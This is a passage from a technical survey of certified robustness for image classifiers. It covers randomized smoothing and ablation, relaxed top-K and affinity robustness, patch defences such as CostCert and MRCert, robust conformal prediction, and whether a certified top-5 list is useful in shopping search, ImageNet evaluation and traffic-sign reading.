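The 2019 results are now well below what smoothing achieves for a single label. Smoothing only works if the base classifier can recognise noisy images, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply for networks trained only on clean ones. One solution is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The theorem still applies, because the noise remover and the classifier together count as one base classifier.

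Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to clean up noisy pictures. They then passed the cleaned images to an off-the-shelf classifier and certified the first label for 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also trained the classifier on the denoising errors that confuse it most. This raised certified top-1 accuracy to 74%, against 68% for Carlini and colleagues' training method in the same test. They tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, but both 71% and 74% are above the 62.8% that Jia and colleagues certified with five labels.

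No one appears to have published top-5 results for these newer classifiers, although the theorem applies to them without change. Under the simple formula, an image with a top-1 radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 has a top-5 radius of at least 0.98. The 74% top-1 accuracy that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified at a radius of 0.5 would therefore also hold for top-5 at a radius of 0.98, whereas their certified top-1 accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is only 64%. The actual top-5 figure is probably higher, since this calculation leaves out every image whose true label ranks second to fifth.

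Recent work on search uses similar ideas for different guarantees. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies that a perturbed image still retrieves the same best-matching text, again a top-1 guarantee. *RobustMask* (2025) uses the term "certified Top-K robustness" for text search, where it means that word substitutions cannot move a document ranked below K into the top K. The image guarantee is instead that the correct label stays in the top k.

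### Attacks on a few arbitrary pixels

Some attacks change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. The number of changed pixels is the ℓ0 norm of the attack. An ℓ2 guarantee converts badly to this setting because overwriting five pixels can change the image by an ℓ2 norm of √15, or about 3.9.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hid random pixels instead of adding noise. Each ablated copy shows only a random selection of pixels, so if the attacker changes just a few, most copies contain none of them. They certified the top label, and Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the method to larger k. They point out that the earlier proof is hard to adapt because it bounds each label independently, while larger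 k requires bounding several rival labels together.

Suppose that an image has $d$ pixels, each copy shows $e$ of them, and the attacker changes $r$. The share of copies that show at least one changed pixel is

$$\beta = 1 - \binom{d-r}{e} \Big/ \binom{d}{e}.$$

This share has the same role as the attack budget in column voting. The label stays in the top k if

$$\underline{p_l} - \beta \;>\; \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{\overline{p}_{S_t} + \beta}{t}.$$

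The full theorem first rounds the probabilities to values possible with a finite number of copies. For k = 1, the true label's probability must exceed its closest rival's by more than $2\beta$. For larger k, the rivals share the affected copies, as they share probability in the ℓ2 theorem. The result is optimal for k = 1. For larger k, a method that uses only these probabilities could certify at most one more pixel.

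On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues show 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in each copy, or 2%. Five changed pixels then affect 9.6% of the copies. The team certified these shares of 500 test images:

| Changed pixels | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-3, converted from the ℓ2 guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 74.0% | 32.6% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 71.2% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 60.8% | 69.2% | 9.0% |

These figures are also statistical, with the same α and number of copies as before. Allowing for false certificates lowers the 69.2% to 68.2%, with 99.9% confidence. The small test set of 500 images creates a larger uncertainty, about four points either way.

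Deterministic methods also exist for changes to scattered pixels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides the input features among several models, so there is a fixed number of votes to count. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) proposes another method, called Box-NN.

### Why five pixels say little about a patch

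A 32 × 32 patch changes 1,024 pixels, about 200 times as many as the attack in the 69.2% result. When each copy shows 1,000 random pixels, an average of about 20 fall inside the patch. Only around one copy in a billion shows no pixels from the patch, so the attacker can influence almost every copy.

Under the condition above, even if every copy of the clean image gets the true label, more than $1/(k+1)$ of the copies must be free of changed pixels. With 1,000 visible pixels, this allows at most 34 changed pixels at k = 1, 68 at k = 3 and 88 at k = 5. Showing fewer pixels would raise these limits, but certifying 1,024 changed pixels at k = 5 would mean showing only about 86 pixels per copy, too few to recognise most objects.

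Column voting works against the same patch because the changed pixels are next to one another. A band 19 pixels wide shows 4,256 pixels, four times as many as a random copy, yet 174 of the 224 bands contain none of the patch. Randomized ablation's guarantee must hold for changed pixels anywhere in the image, so it is no stronger when they are close together. But it also covers five changed pixels in five different places, which could affect 95 of the 224 bands in column voting.

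## Guarantees on a set of labels when the true label is unknown

Leino and Fredrikson object in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) that a certificate that depends on the true label gives no clear way to certify a new image, because its true label is unknown. They raise this objection to Jia and colleagues' smoothing certificate, but it applies equally to PatchGuard and CostCert.

When the true label is unknown, a system could certify its own first choice, since Jia and colleagues' theorem gives a radius for any label. Leino and Fredrikson find this unsatisfactory because the reason for returning several labels is that any of them may be correct. They want a guarantee that covers the whole set.

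### Why a fixed top-k set is not a weaker guarantee

Let $F^k(x)$ be the set of the k labels that the classifier ranks highest for an image x, ignoring their order. The image is top-k robust if this set stays the same under every perturbation with a norm of at most ε. Checking this doesn't require the true label, but the condition does not become easier to meet as k grows.

Suppose a classifier of big cats gives the scores below, and no allowed perturbation can change the difference between any two scores by more than 2.5. A set of labels is then stable if its lowest score is more than 2.5 above the highest score outside it.

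| Image | Leopard | Jaguar | Cheetah | Lion | Tiger | Stable sets of up to three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | leopard |
| B | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | leopard and jaguar |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |

Image A has the same pattern as Leino and Fredrikson's example. It is top-1 robust because no allowed perturbation can raise the jaguar score above the leopard score. It is not top-2 robust because a perturbation can raise the cheetah score above the jaguar score, which changes the top-2 set to leopard and cheetah. Top-2 robustness therefore doesn't relax top-1 robustness the way top-2 accuracy relaxes top-1 accuracy, since top-1 accuracy always implies top-2 accuracy.

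Their solution is to let k vary. An image has relaxed top-K robustness if at least one set of up to K labels is stable:

$$\exists\, k \le K \;\; \forall x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon: \quad F^k(x') = F^k(x).$$

With K = 2, images A and B both qualify. Any top-1 robust image qualifies for every K, so this is a relaxation of top-1 robustness. (The published formula reverses the two quantifiers, which would let k differ between perturbations, but the explanation and the proof use a single k.) If no set is stable, the system rejects the image.

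If the true label of image C is leopard, a certificate tied to that label would succeed for k = 3, because only jaguar and cheetah could score higher than leopard. But the true label is unknown, so the system needs a stable set of up to three labels. The scores are evenly spaced, so no such set exists and the system rejects the image.

### Limiting which labels may appear together

Relaxed top-K robustness limits the size of the stable set but not its contents. Affinity robustness also requires the stable set to lie inside a single affinity set, a group of labels that the defender considers acceptable to confuse. If an image's stable set contains leopard and jaguar, the system rejects the image unless some affinity set includes both labels.

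Leino and Fredrikson apply this to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses between five instructions, from "hard left" to "hard right". They make each pair of neighbouring instructions an affinity set, so an attack might make the network confuse "left" with "hard left" but never with "right". On synthetic data, their network gave a correct and certified answer for 74.9% of inputs and rejected 19.5%. The network needs one run per input, whereas an earlier formal method took 7.6 hours on average for each input it certified.

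### Computing the margin

The proof needs a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use this constant to convert the lead of the first label into a certified radius. For ℓ2 perturbations, the radius is the lead divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. With a lead of 3 and a constant of 10, no perturbation with a norm below 0.21 can change the first label.

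Leino and Fredrikson use a separate constant $K_{ji}$ for each pair of labels, which limits how fast the difference between their scores $f_j$ and $f_i$ can change. The margin for the k highest labels is the smallest lead that any label inside the set has over any label outside it, after subtracting the largest possible change:

$$m^k(x) = \min_{j \in F^k(x),\; i \notin F^k(x)} \big[\, f_j(x) - f_i(x) - \varepsilon K_{ji} \,\big].$$

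If $m^k(x)$ is positive, the set is stable. The network's overall margin $m(x)$ is the largest $m^k(x)$ for k from 1 to K. For image B, where $\varepsilon K_{ji}$ is 2.5 for every pair, the margins for one, two and three labels are −1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, so the overall margin is 1.5.

The network also has an output for rejection, whose score is the highest label score minus $m(x)$. For image B the rejection score is 7.5, which is below the leopard's 9, so the network accepts the image. For image C every margin is −1.5, so the rejection score is 10.5 and the network rejects the image. Because rejection is an output like the others, training can discourage it, which leads the network to leave a wide gap somewhere below its top few labels.

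Without such training, the method would certify little. The exact constant of a trained network is unknown, and Brau and colleagues note that the easily computed estimate, the product of all the layers' constants, is usually far too large. Leino and Fredrikson use this estimate and acknowledge that it may make the network reject more images than necessary. Unlike randomized smoothing, the method requires only one run per image and no random sampling.

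### Results on three datasets

Leino and Fredrikson chose datasets with many similar or overlapping classes, including EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures in ten land-use classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class selection of small ImageNet pictures. They trained a separate network for each guarantee and averaged the results over ten runs, except for the ordinary Tiny-ImageNet figures, which come from earlier work. The perturbation limit was 0.141, enough to change every colour value in a CIFAR-100 picture by about two thirds of a brightness step.

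An image counts towards certified accuracy if its largest stable set of at most K labels contains the true label. The last column below is certified accuracy divided by the share of images the network accepted.

| Dataset | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Rejected | Accepted images whose set has the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | First label | 86.2% | 74.9% | 20.4% | 94% |
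| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 98.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | First label | 47.3% | 28.1% | 64.0% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 70.6% | 36.0% | 56.2% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | Superclass affinity | 52.0% | 32.3% | 59.9% | 81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | First label | 34.6% | 22.4% | 63.9% | 62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 53.7% | 27.7% | 44.7% | 50% |

Certified accuracy rises by 15.9 points on EuroSAT, 7.9 on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. The EuroSAT guarantee is also the least specific, since a set may contain three of the dataset's ten labels.

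On Tiny-ImageNet, the relaxed network accepts 19.2 percentage points more images than the ordinary one, but its certified accuracy is only 5.3 points higher. Half of the sets it certifies don't contain the true label. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate proves that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, and that a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified region.

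The gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet also come entirely from the easier clean measure. Certified accuracy falls from 59% to 51% of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and from 65% to 52% on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas with CostCert this share rose with k. The share falls partly because clean accuracy counts a true label anywhere in the top five. If only the first two labels form a stable set, a true label in fourth place counts towards clean accuracy but not certified accuracy.

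### What the stable sets contain

CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each. The relaxed top-5 network received no information about these groups, yet 78% of its certified sets fall within one superclass. This figure includes any single-label sets, which fall within a superclass automatically, so the share among sets of two or more labels is lower if any exist. Leino and Fredrikson do not say how many sets have a single label.

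Discarding the other 22% of sets would raise the rejection rate from 56.2% to about 66%. The network trained with the superclasses as affinity sets rejects only 59.9%, so training for the intended groups works better than filtering afterwards.

On EuroSAT, much of the difficulty comes from labels that are not mutually exclusive. Each picture has one label, but a picture labelled "highway" may show a road through farmland or across a river. The ordinary network rejected 39% of the highway pictures, and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those. Many of the label sets it certified for them combined "highway" with "annual crop" or "residential buildings", which matched what the pictures showed.

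Leino and Fredrikson also tried allowing a few specific confusions between classes. Letting any class share a set with "highway" and "river" raised certified accuracy from 74.9% to 79.8%, and also allowing the two visually similar crop classes to share a set raised it to 81.9%. Together, these exceptions recover 7.0 of the 15.9 points that the relaxed top-3 guarantee gains. Leino and Fredrikson argue that it may not matter if an attacker can control which of several plausible labels the classifier predicts, as long as the attacker can't cause arbitrary mistakes.

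### Why these gains differ from true-label gains

The 7.9-point gain on CIFAR-100 and CostCert's 27.7-point gain with 2.4% patches measure different things. CostCert requires only the true label to stay in the top five, while relaxed top-5 robustness requires an entire set of labels to stay the same. If that set contains the true label, the image is also 5-certified against the same perturbations. Image C shows that the reverse doesn't hold, so relaxed certified accuracy is a lower bound on the certified top-5 accuracy of the same network.

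The experiments also differ in their classifiers and attacks. CostCert's figures for different k come from one classifier, so they show the effect of k alone, whereas Leino and Fredrikson trained a new network for each guarantee. Their training may itself have helped, since the relaxed CIFAR-100 network gave a single-label guarantee to 5% of the images that the ordinary network had rejected. CostCert considers attacks confined to a patch, while Leino and Fredrikson consider faint changes across the whole image.

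Lipschitz networks have improved considerably since 2021. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales them to between one and two billion parameters and reports the best certified accuracy for this type of network on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Its figures are for the top-ranked label, so they don't show how much a relaxed guarantee would add today.

### Images that may already carry a patch

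A certificate for a received image is useful under attack only if it also covers the original image. If the attack perturbed the image by at most ε, the original is within ε of the received image, so a set of labels certified not to change within that distance is the set the classifier would have returned for the original. The same holds for patches, because restoring the pixels under the patch is one of the changes that a patch attack allows.

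PatchCleanser's two-round masking can't provide such a certificate. Without the true label, its test would have to compare the network's label for every masked copy with its label for the received image. If an attack has changed the label of the received image, the network will give a different label to the copy whose mask hides the patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that every successfully attacked version of a certified image fails this test, so it gets no certificate.

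Their MRCert solves this with more masks. A proof for a patched image must cover every further patch that someone could add to it, and some of the resulting images differ from the original by two patches. MRCert proceeds as follows:

1. If all copies with two masks get the same label as the unmasked image, it returns that label. It adds a certificate if all copies with three masks agree as well.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a first mask whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks, and returns that label. It adds a certificate if some first mask's copy keeps its label under any three further masks.
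3. If no such mask exists, it looks for a pair of masks whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks, and returns that label without a certificate.
4. If that fails too, it returns the label of the unmasked image without a certificate.

If a clean image keeps its label under any four masks, every version of it with one patch gets the same label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call such an image round-trip certified. They compared MRCert on ImageNet with PatchCURE and with a voting defence that can also certify received images:

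| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

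Certifying received images reduces the number of images that can be certified. Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert certifies 13.9 percentage points fewer clean images than PatchCURE, and only 15.6% of images are guaranteed to keep their certificate after an attack. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with real patches of this size. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of the successfully attacked images, while PatchCURE did so for none. PatchCURE returned the correct label for more of the patched images overall (62.2%, against 49.0% for MRCert), but it could not prove which of its answers were safe.

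MRCert's certificate assumes that the received image has at most one patch of the stated size. It guarantees that the label is the one the original image would have received, though that label may be wrong. The proof covers a single label. It would also hold for a set of labels on which all the masked copies agree, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

Column voting could also certify a set, but it would lose CostCert's advantage. To change the set of the top k labels, an attacker only needs to promote one outside label above one label in the set, and can use the whole attack budget to do so. Certification therefore requires the weakest label in the set to lead the strongest label outside it by more than Δ clean votes at every patch position. This condition follows from the voting rule, and there appear to be no published measurements of how many images meet it.

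### Conformal prediction: choosing the set size to reach a target

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a new image's true label without knowing that label. It uses separate labelled images to learn how large a set of labels must be to contain the true label most of the time. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each labelled image gets a score that is high when the network rates the true label as implausible. With 999 such images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

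If the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the order. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. The size of the set varies because a clear image may have only one plausible label, while a confusing image may have dozens.

This argument fails under attack because an altered image no longer comes from the same source. Robust conformal prediction compensates by accepting more labels. Massena and colleagues use a Lipschitz network, which bounds how much a perturbation of norm ε can raise any label's score. They raise the threshold by that amount, so the true label stays in the set whenever it would have been there without the attack. On ImageNet, with a target of 90% and perturbations of up to 0.02, their sets contained 111 labels on average. An earlier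 method based on smoothing returned all 1,000 labels for every image in the same comparison.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, obtain much smaller sets by adding noise. They add Gaussian noise once to every labelled image and once to the new one, and then run the ordinary procedure with a higher target. The smoothing limits apply to the probability that the set contains the true label, so a perturbation of norm $r$ can reduce that probability only by a known amount. To keep $1-\alpha$ under attack, they aim for

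$$1 - \alpha' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

A 90% guarantee with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25 requires a target of 96.3% on clean images. The probability differs between images, but the lower limit is a convex function of it, so the average of the limits is at least the limit at the average probability. The guarantee therefore holds on average across images. The noise on the new image must be fresh, because an attacker who knew it in advance could design a perturbation around it.

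Earlier smoothing methods needed many noisy copies of each image. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) had already reduced the number from around 10,000 to 150 on CIFAR-10. With a large ImageNet model, the single-copy method takes under three minutes for 5,000 images, compared with almost six hours for the earlier method at 128 copies. Its drawback is that the set for a given image varies more between runs.

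The table gives the single-copy method's results on ImageNet with a ResNet and a 90% guarantee:

| Perturbation limit | Average set size | Sets with one label | Sets with up to 5 labels | Sets with up to 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.0 | 13.9% | 43.0% | 62.6% |
| 0.12 | 18.2 | 12.0% | 38.3% | 56.0% |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 8.2% | 28.8% | 43.2% |
| 0.50 | 98.5 | 3.6% | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 275.2 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 11.5% |
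| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zargarbashi and colleagues warn against judging a method by its average set size. A method that returns one label for half of the images and all 1,000 for the rest averages about 500 labels, yet is more useful than one that always returns 100. The share of short sets is therefore more informative, if those sets are reliable. In their tests, sets of up to five and up to ten labels contained the true label more than 90% of the time.

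Jia and colleagues' top-5 certificate fixes the number of labels the user has to check, whereas conformal prediction fixes the coverage. At a limit of 0.5 and with a similar network, their five-label lists are certified for only 62.8% of images, while the conformal method guarantees 90% coverage with sets that average 98.5 labels.

A 90% guarantee is an average over images, so coverage may be much lower for a difficult class. Massena and colleagues also propose keeping the ordinary, shorter sets and counting, on further labelled images, how often the true label provably stays in the set when the image is perturbed. They then correct the result for sampling error. This is in effect certified top-k accuracy with k varying from image to image. They found a mistake in two earlier bounds of this kind and avoid it by using labelled images that had no role in setting the threshold.

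Averaging can also reduce the computation needed for stability certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most of the sampling in randomized smoothing with a quick test tuned on unlabelled images. Some images may pass the test even though an attack has changed their first label, but on average these make up at most 5% of all images. On ImageNet with perturbations of up to 0.14, 56.1% of images passed with 51 network runs each, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs each. This guarantee, too, covers only the first label.

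## Shopping search, ImageNet labels and traffic signs: when a place in the top five is enough

A certified list of five labels is useful only if a person or another system can pick the right label from it. Whether they can depends on the task. Shopping by photograph, scoring classifiers on ImageNet and reading traffic signs differ in who or what uses the list and in how much harm a wrong entry can do.

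### Shopping by photograph

Zhou and colleagues motivate CostCert with shopping apps in which a customer photographs a product and gets a ranked list of matches. They show two products with small printed patches stuck on. On Taobao, the correct match fell to second place, and on JD.com it fell out of the top two. A customer looking through a page of results would probably still have found the Taobao match.

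In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) photographed four products from five angles and four distances, 80 pictures in all. Without patches, Taobao put the correct answer first for every picture and JD.com did so for 95% of them. With patches, accuracy fell to 56.25% on Taobao and 55% on JD.com. A milk product was identified as "decorations" and a plastic cup as "aluminum foil".

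Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in automatic check-out, where a camera identifies the goods and the shop charges the customer without a cashier. A top-five guarantee is of little use there because the shop has to charge for each item as one specific product. It helps more in a search app, where the customer is holding the product and can compare it with each result.

Liu and colleagues report only top-1 accuracy for the two shopping sites. They also report top-3 and top-5 accuracy for their digital tests, which used 200 types of grocery product and patches covering about 0.4% of the picture. When they designed patches on one network and tried them on another, a ResNet-101, the correct product ranked first in 22.2% of pictures, in the top three in 51.3%, and in the top five in 60.3%.

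These top-five figures probably overstate how safe a list is, because the attack was designed only to displace the correct class from first place. Its training procedure minimises the probability of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, which favours raising a single wrong class. To push the correct class out of the top five, an attacker could use the fifth-strongest rival in that formula instead.

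*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-Box Attack* and *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, two 2022 papers cited by Zhou and colleagues, describe attacks that alter an image so that its true label is missing from the top k. They show that attackers can target longer lists, but a patch certificate gives no protection against these attacks because they spread small changes over the whole image.

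### What an attacker can put on the list

Even when the guarantee holds, an attacker may be able to choose the other four entries. Zhou and colleagues worry about counterfeit goods appearing first, or toxic herbs in apps that identify Chinese medicinal herbs from photographs. A 5-certified image can still have such an entry in first place.

A certificate for the first label doesn't protect the rest of the list either. The lower places are even easier to take, because a label can enter the list without overtaking the true one. Suppose a patch can change 50 of CostCert's 224 votes. Of the other 174, 150 go to the true label and no other label gets more than five. No attack can take first place from the true label, but an attacker can put any four other labels on the list by giving each of them 12 votes.

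How much a wrong entry in the results matters depends on how well the customer can tell the entries apart. Someone who photographs a carton of milk will ignore a result for decorations. A counterfeit is harder to reject because it is made to look like the original, and a buyer may not be able to tell two dried herbs apart. In these cases, the customer is most likely to be fooled by the entries an attacker would want to add.

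CostCert's proof covers a fixed set of labels, but a shop's results are individual listings from many sellers. So a proof that "handbag" stays in the top five doesn't limit which handbags the shop shows under that label.

### Why ImageNet allows five guesses

ImageNet's organisers allowed five guesses because each picture has one official label but may show several objects. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) points out that the organisers neither explained why they chose five nor reported the average number of objects per picture. It proposes returning five labels on average, with fewer for clear pictures and more for confusing ones. On unattacked ImageNet pictures, this reduced the error rate by about 37% compared with always returning five.

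The organisers believed that the labels were accurate. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, they report finding five errors (0.3%) in 1,500 test images they checked by hand, but later studies found many more.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace many of the problems to how ImageNet's organisers collected labels. The organisers searched the web for each class name and then asked annotators which of the resulting pictures contained that class. The annotators didn't know what the other classes were, so someone checking pictures of one of ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds could easily accept a picture of another.

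Tsipras and colleagues had people re-annotate 10,000 ImageNet images and found that 2,156 showed objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object belonged to a class other than the one in the official label.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the newest full relabelling. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from AI models, reviewed all 50,000 validation images. They found that 33.3% have several valid labels and about 12% have a wrong official label. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. In an earlier study covering 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the same group found that about 5% of images show nothing from any ImageNet class.

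Four older relabelling projects found multiple valid labels in 11.0% to 21.6% of images. The share depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image. Volkov and colleagues began by labelling every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels across, and later limited the task to objects that people notice immediately. They attribute their higher figure to the exhaustive first stage.

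Wrong labels are more common among images that classifiers find difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used the new annotations to check 5,464 ImageNet pictures in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark and found that 32% had no correct label. Images without a certificate may also be mislabelled unusually often. If an image's official label is wrong, a certificate proves only that the wrong label stays on the top-k list.

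### How much of the top-five gain comes from arbitrary labels

Tsipras and colleagues studied images for which a model's first answer differed from the ImageNet label but the label was among the model's top five answers. For the more recent models as of 2020, the first answer and the label named two different objects in the image in only about 20% of these cases. The researchers concluded that top-5 accuracy may hide real mistakes about single objects.

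*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes a much larger share of errors to the labels, finding that missing labels explain up to 60% of top-1 errors. The two figures have different denominators, since the 60% is a share of all top-1 errors, including those where the official label is outside the top five. Tsipras and colleagues also used a narrower test that excludes cases where two labels fit the same object, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

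CostCert's clean accuracy rises by 17.4 points between k = 1 and k = 5. If arbitrary labels caused 20% of that rise, 3.5 points would come from harmless errors and 13.9 from real ones. If they caused 60%, the split would be 10.4 and 7.0. These splits are only rough estimates for CostCert, because both percentages come from other classifiers.

The 25.4-point rise in certified accuracy against 2% patches needs a different analysis because an attacker chooses the wrong answers. Under attack, the four extra labels may name things that aren't in the picture.

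Some failures at k = 1 are harmless. Suppose a picture shows a strawberry and an apple, its official label is "strawberry", and a patch can change 50 votes. The clean votes are 90 for "strawberry", 70 for "apple" and 14 for other labels. An attacker can put "apple" first with 20 votes, so the image is not 1-certified. But "toaster" would need at least 76 votes to tie with "strawberry", so the first label will describe the picture whatever the patch does. CostCert still certifies the image only from k = 2.

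A certificate could check for this directly. Let $V$ be the set of labels that correctly describe the picture, and $\alpha_y$ the clean votes for label $y$. The first answer always belongs to $V$ if, at every patch position,

$$\max_{y \in V} \alpha_y \;>\; \max_{y \notin V} \alpha_y + \Delta.$$

This follows from the voting rule, because the strongest valid label keeps its clean votes and no invalid label can gain more than $\Delta$. CostCert's votes and the new ImageNet annotations would be enough to count how many images pass. That count would show how much of the top-five gain comes from arbitrary labels, but nobody appears to have published it.

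### Certifying every object in the picture

As another extension for pictures with several true labels, Zhou and colleagues suggest running CostCert's test on each label in turn. If every label passes, they all stay in the top k, though Zhou and colleagues leave the formal proof and experiments to future work. A fixed k of five would often be too small, since Volkov and colleagues drew boxes with at least five different labels in 3,840 of the 50,000 images.

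PatchDEMUX runs a separate certified yes-or-no test for each class, so the length of its list is not fixed. Jacob and colleagues measure its guarantee with certified recall, the share of objects it is guaranteed to find under attack, and certified precision, a lower bound on the share of reported labels that are correct. Unlike certified top-k accuracy, certified precision bounds how many false labels an attacker can add.

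The number of false labels depends on how readily the classifier reports an object. The table gives results on MS-COCO against patches covering 2% of the image:

| Recall | Precision on clean images | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| 75% | 87.8% | 26.4% |

Recall means ordinary recall in the second column and certified recall in the third. If the user wants a guarantee of finding three quarters of the objects, almost three quarters of the reported labels could be false in the worst case. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the loss to small objects, which PatchCleanser's masks can hide completely. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, average precision was 92.6% on clean images, and certified average precision was 56.0%.

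*WIP*, a 2024 workshop paper by Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, presented the first version of the method. It reported certified precision of 47.4% and certified recall of 38.6% on MS-COCO at one fixed setting. On clean images, the defended classifier had a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 61.8%. One run of the network gives the answers for all classes, so the computation doesn't grow in proportion to the number of classes.

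For a picture with several objects, this is a more direct guarantee than a place in the top five, because it covers every object and limits the number of false labels. It could be hard to extend to ImageNet, where a picture of one object has 999 absent classes. If the proof failed for 1% of them, about ten false labels could appear. A single patch might cause fewer, because many of those failures could require patches in different places.

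### Traffic signs

A vehicle usually has to act on a sign within seconds and without asking anyone. Zhou and colleagues tested CostCert on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The values are percentages of 12,630 test images:

| k | Chance rate | Clean accuracy | Certified, 0.4% patch | Certified, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 73.0 | 47.3 | 30.1 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 85.8 | 62.1 | 46.6 |
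| 3 | 7.0 | 90.6 | 69.9 | 56.3 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 93.0 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 66.8 |

Against the larger patch, certified accuracy more than doubles from k = 1 to k = 5, a gain of 36.7 points. Using the same split as before, 8.8 of those points come from higher clean accuracy and 27.9 from a larger certified share.

A guarantee that the correct sign is among the top five predictions is of little use to a vehicle if the five are "stop", "no entry", "yield" and two speed limits. The vehicle can't follow all of them, and an attacker may have put the first one at the top of the list.

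The vehicle could, for example, make better use of the list by acting only when all five labels call for the same action. If the true sign is on the list, that action must be correct, so an attacker could stop the vehicle from acting but couldn't make it take the wrong action. With a 2.4% patch, this would hold for at least the 66.8% of signs that are 5-certified.

Under this rule, the vehicle might almost never act. Five warning signs may all mean "slow down", but the fourth and fifth labels often have few votes and could be anything. An attacker also needs few votes to add a label that breaks the agreement. Affinity robustness addresses this by certifying a set of acceptable labels, while CostCert certifies only the true label.

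If the list includes the true speed limit, a vehicle can avoid exceeding it by obeying the lowest limit listed. But an attacker who adds "20" to the list could make cars brake sharply on a motorway, which is also dangerous.

A system could also use a second source, such as a map, to choose among the five, but that source has to be reliable on its own. If an old map gives a limit of 50 where roadworks have reduced it to 30, an attacker can add "50" to the list and the map will appear to confirm it. Photographing the sign again helps less, because the patch is still there, and Liu and colleagues' patches caused errors in pictures taken from a range of angles and distances.

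### When the longer list is worth having

The later step has to choose well enough to justify giving up a guarantee on the first label. Let $s$ be the share of 5-certified images for which it picks the true label, even when an attacker has chosen the other entries. At least $s \times acc_{cert}(5)$ of the final answers are then correct. This beats a defence that certifies a single answer only if

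$$s > \frac{\text{certified top-1 accuracy of the other defence}}{\text{certified top-5 accuracy}}.$$

The table compares CostCert's five labels with PatchCleanser's single answer, using the certified accuracies given earlier:

| Dataset and patch size | CostCert, top-5 | PatchCleanser, top-1 | Required $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 95% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 94% |
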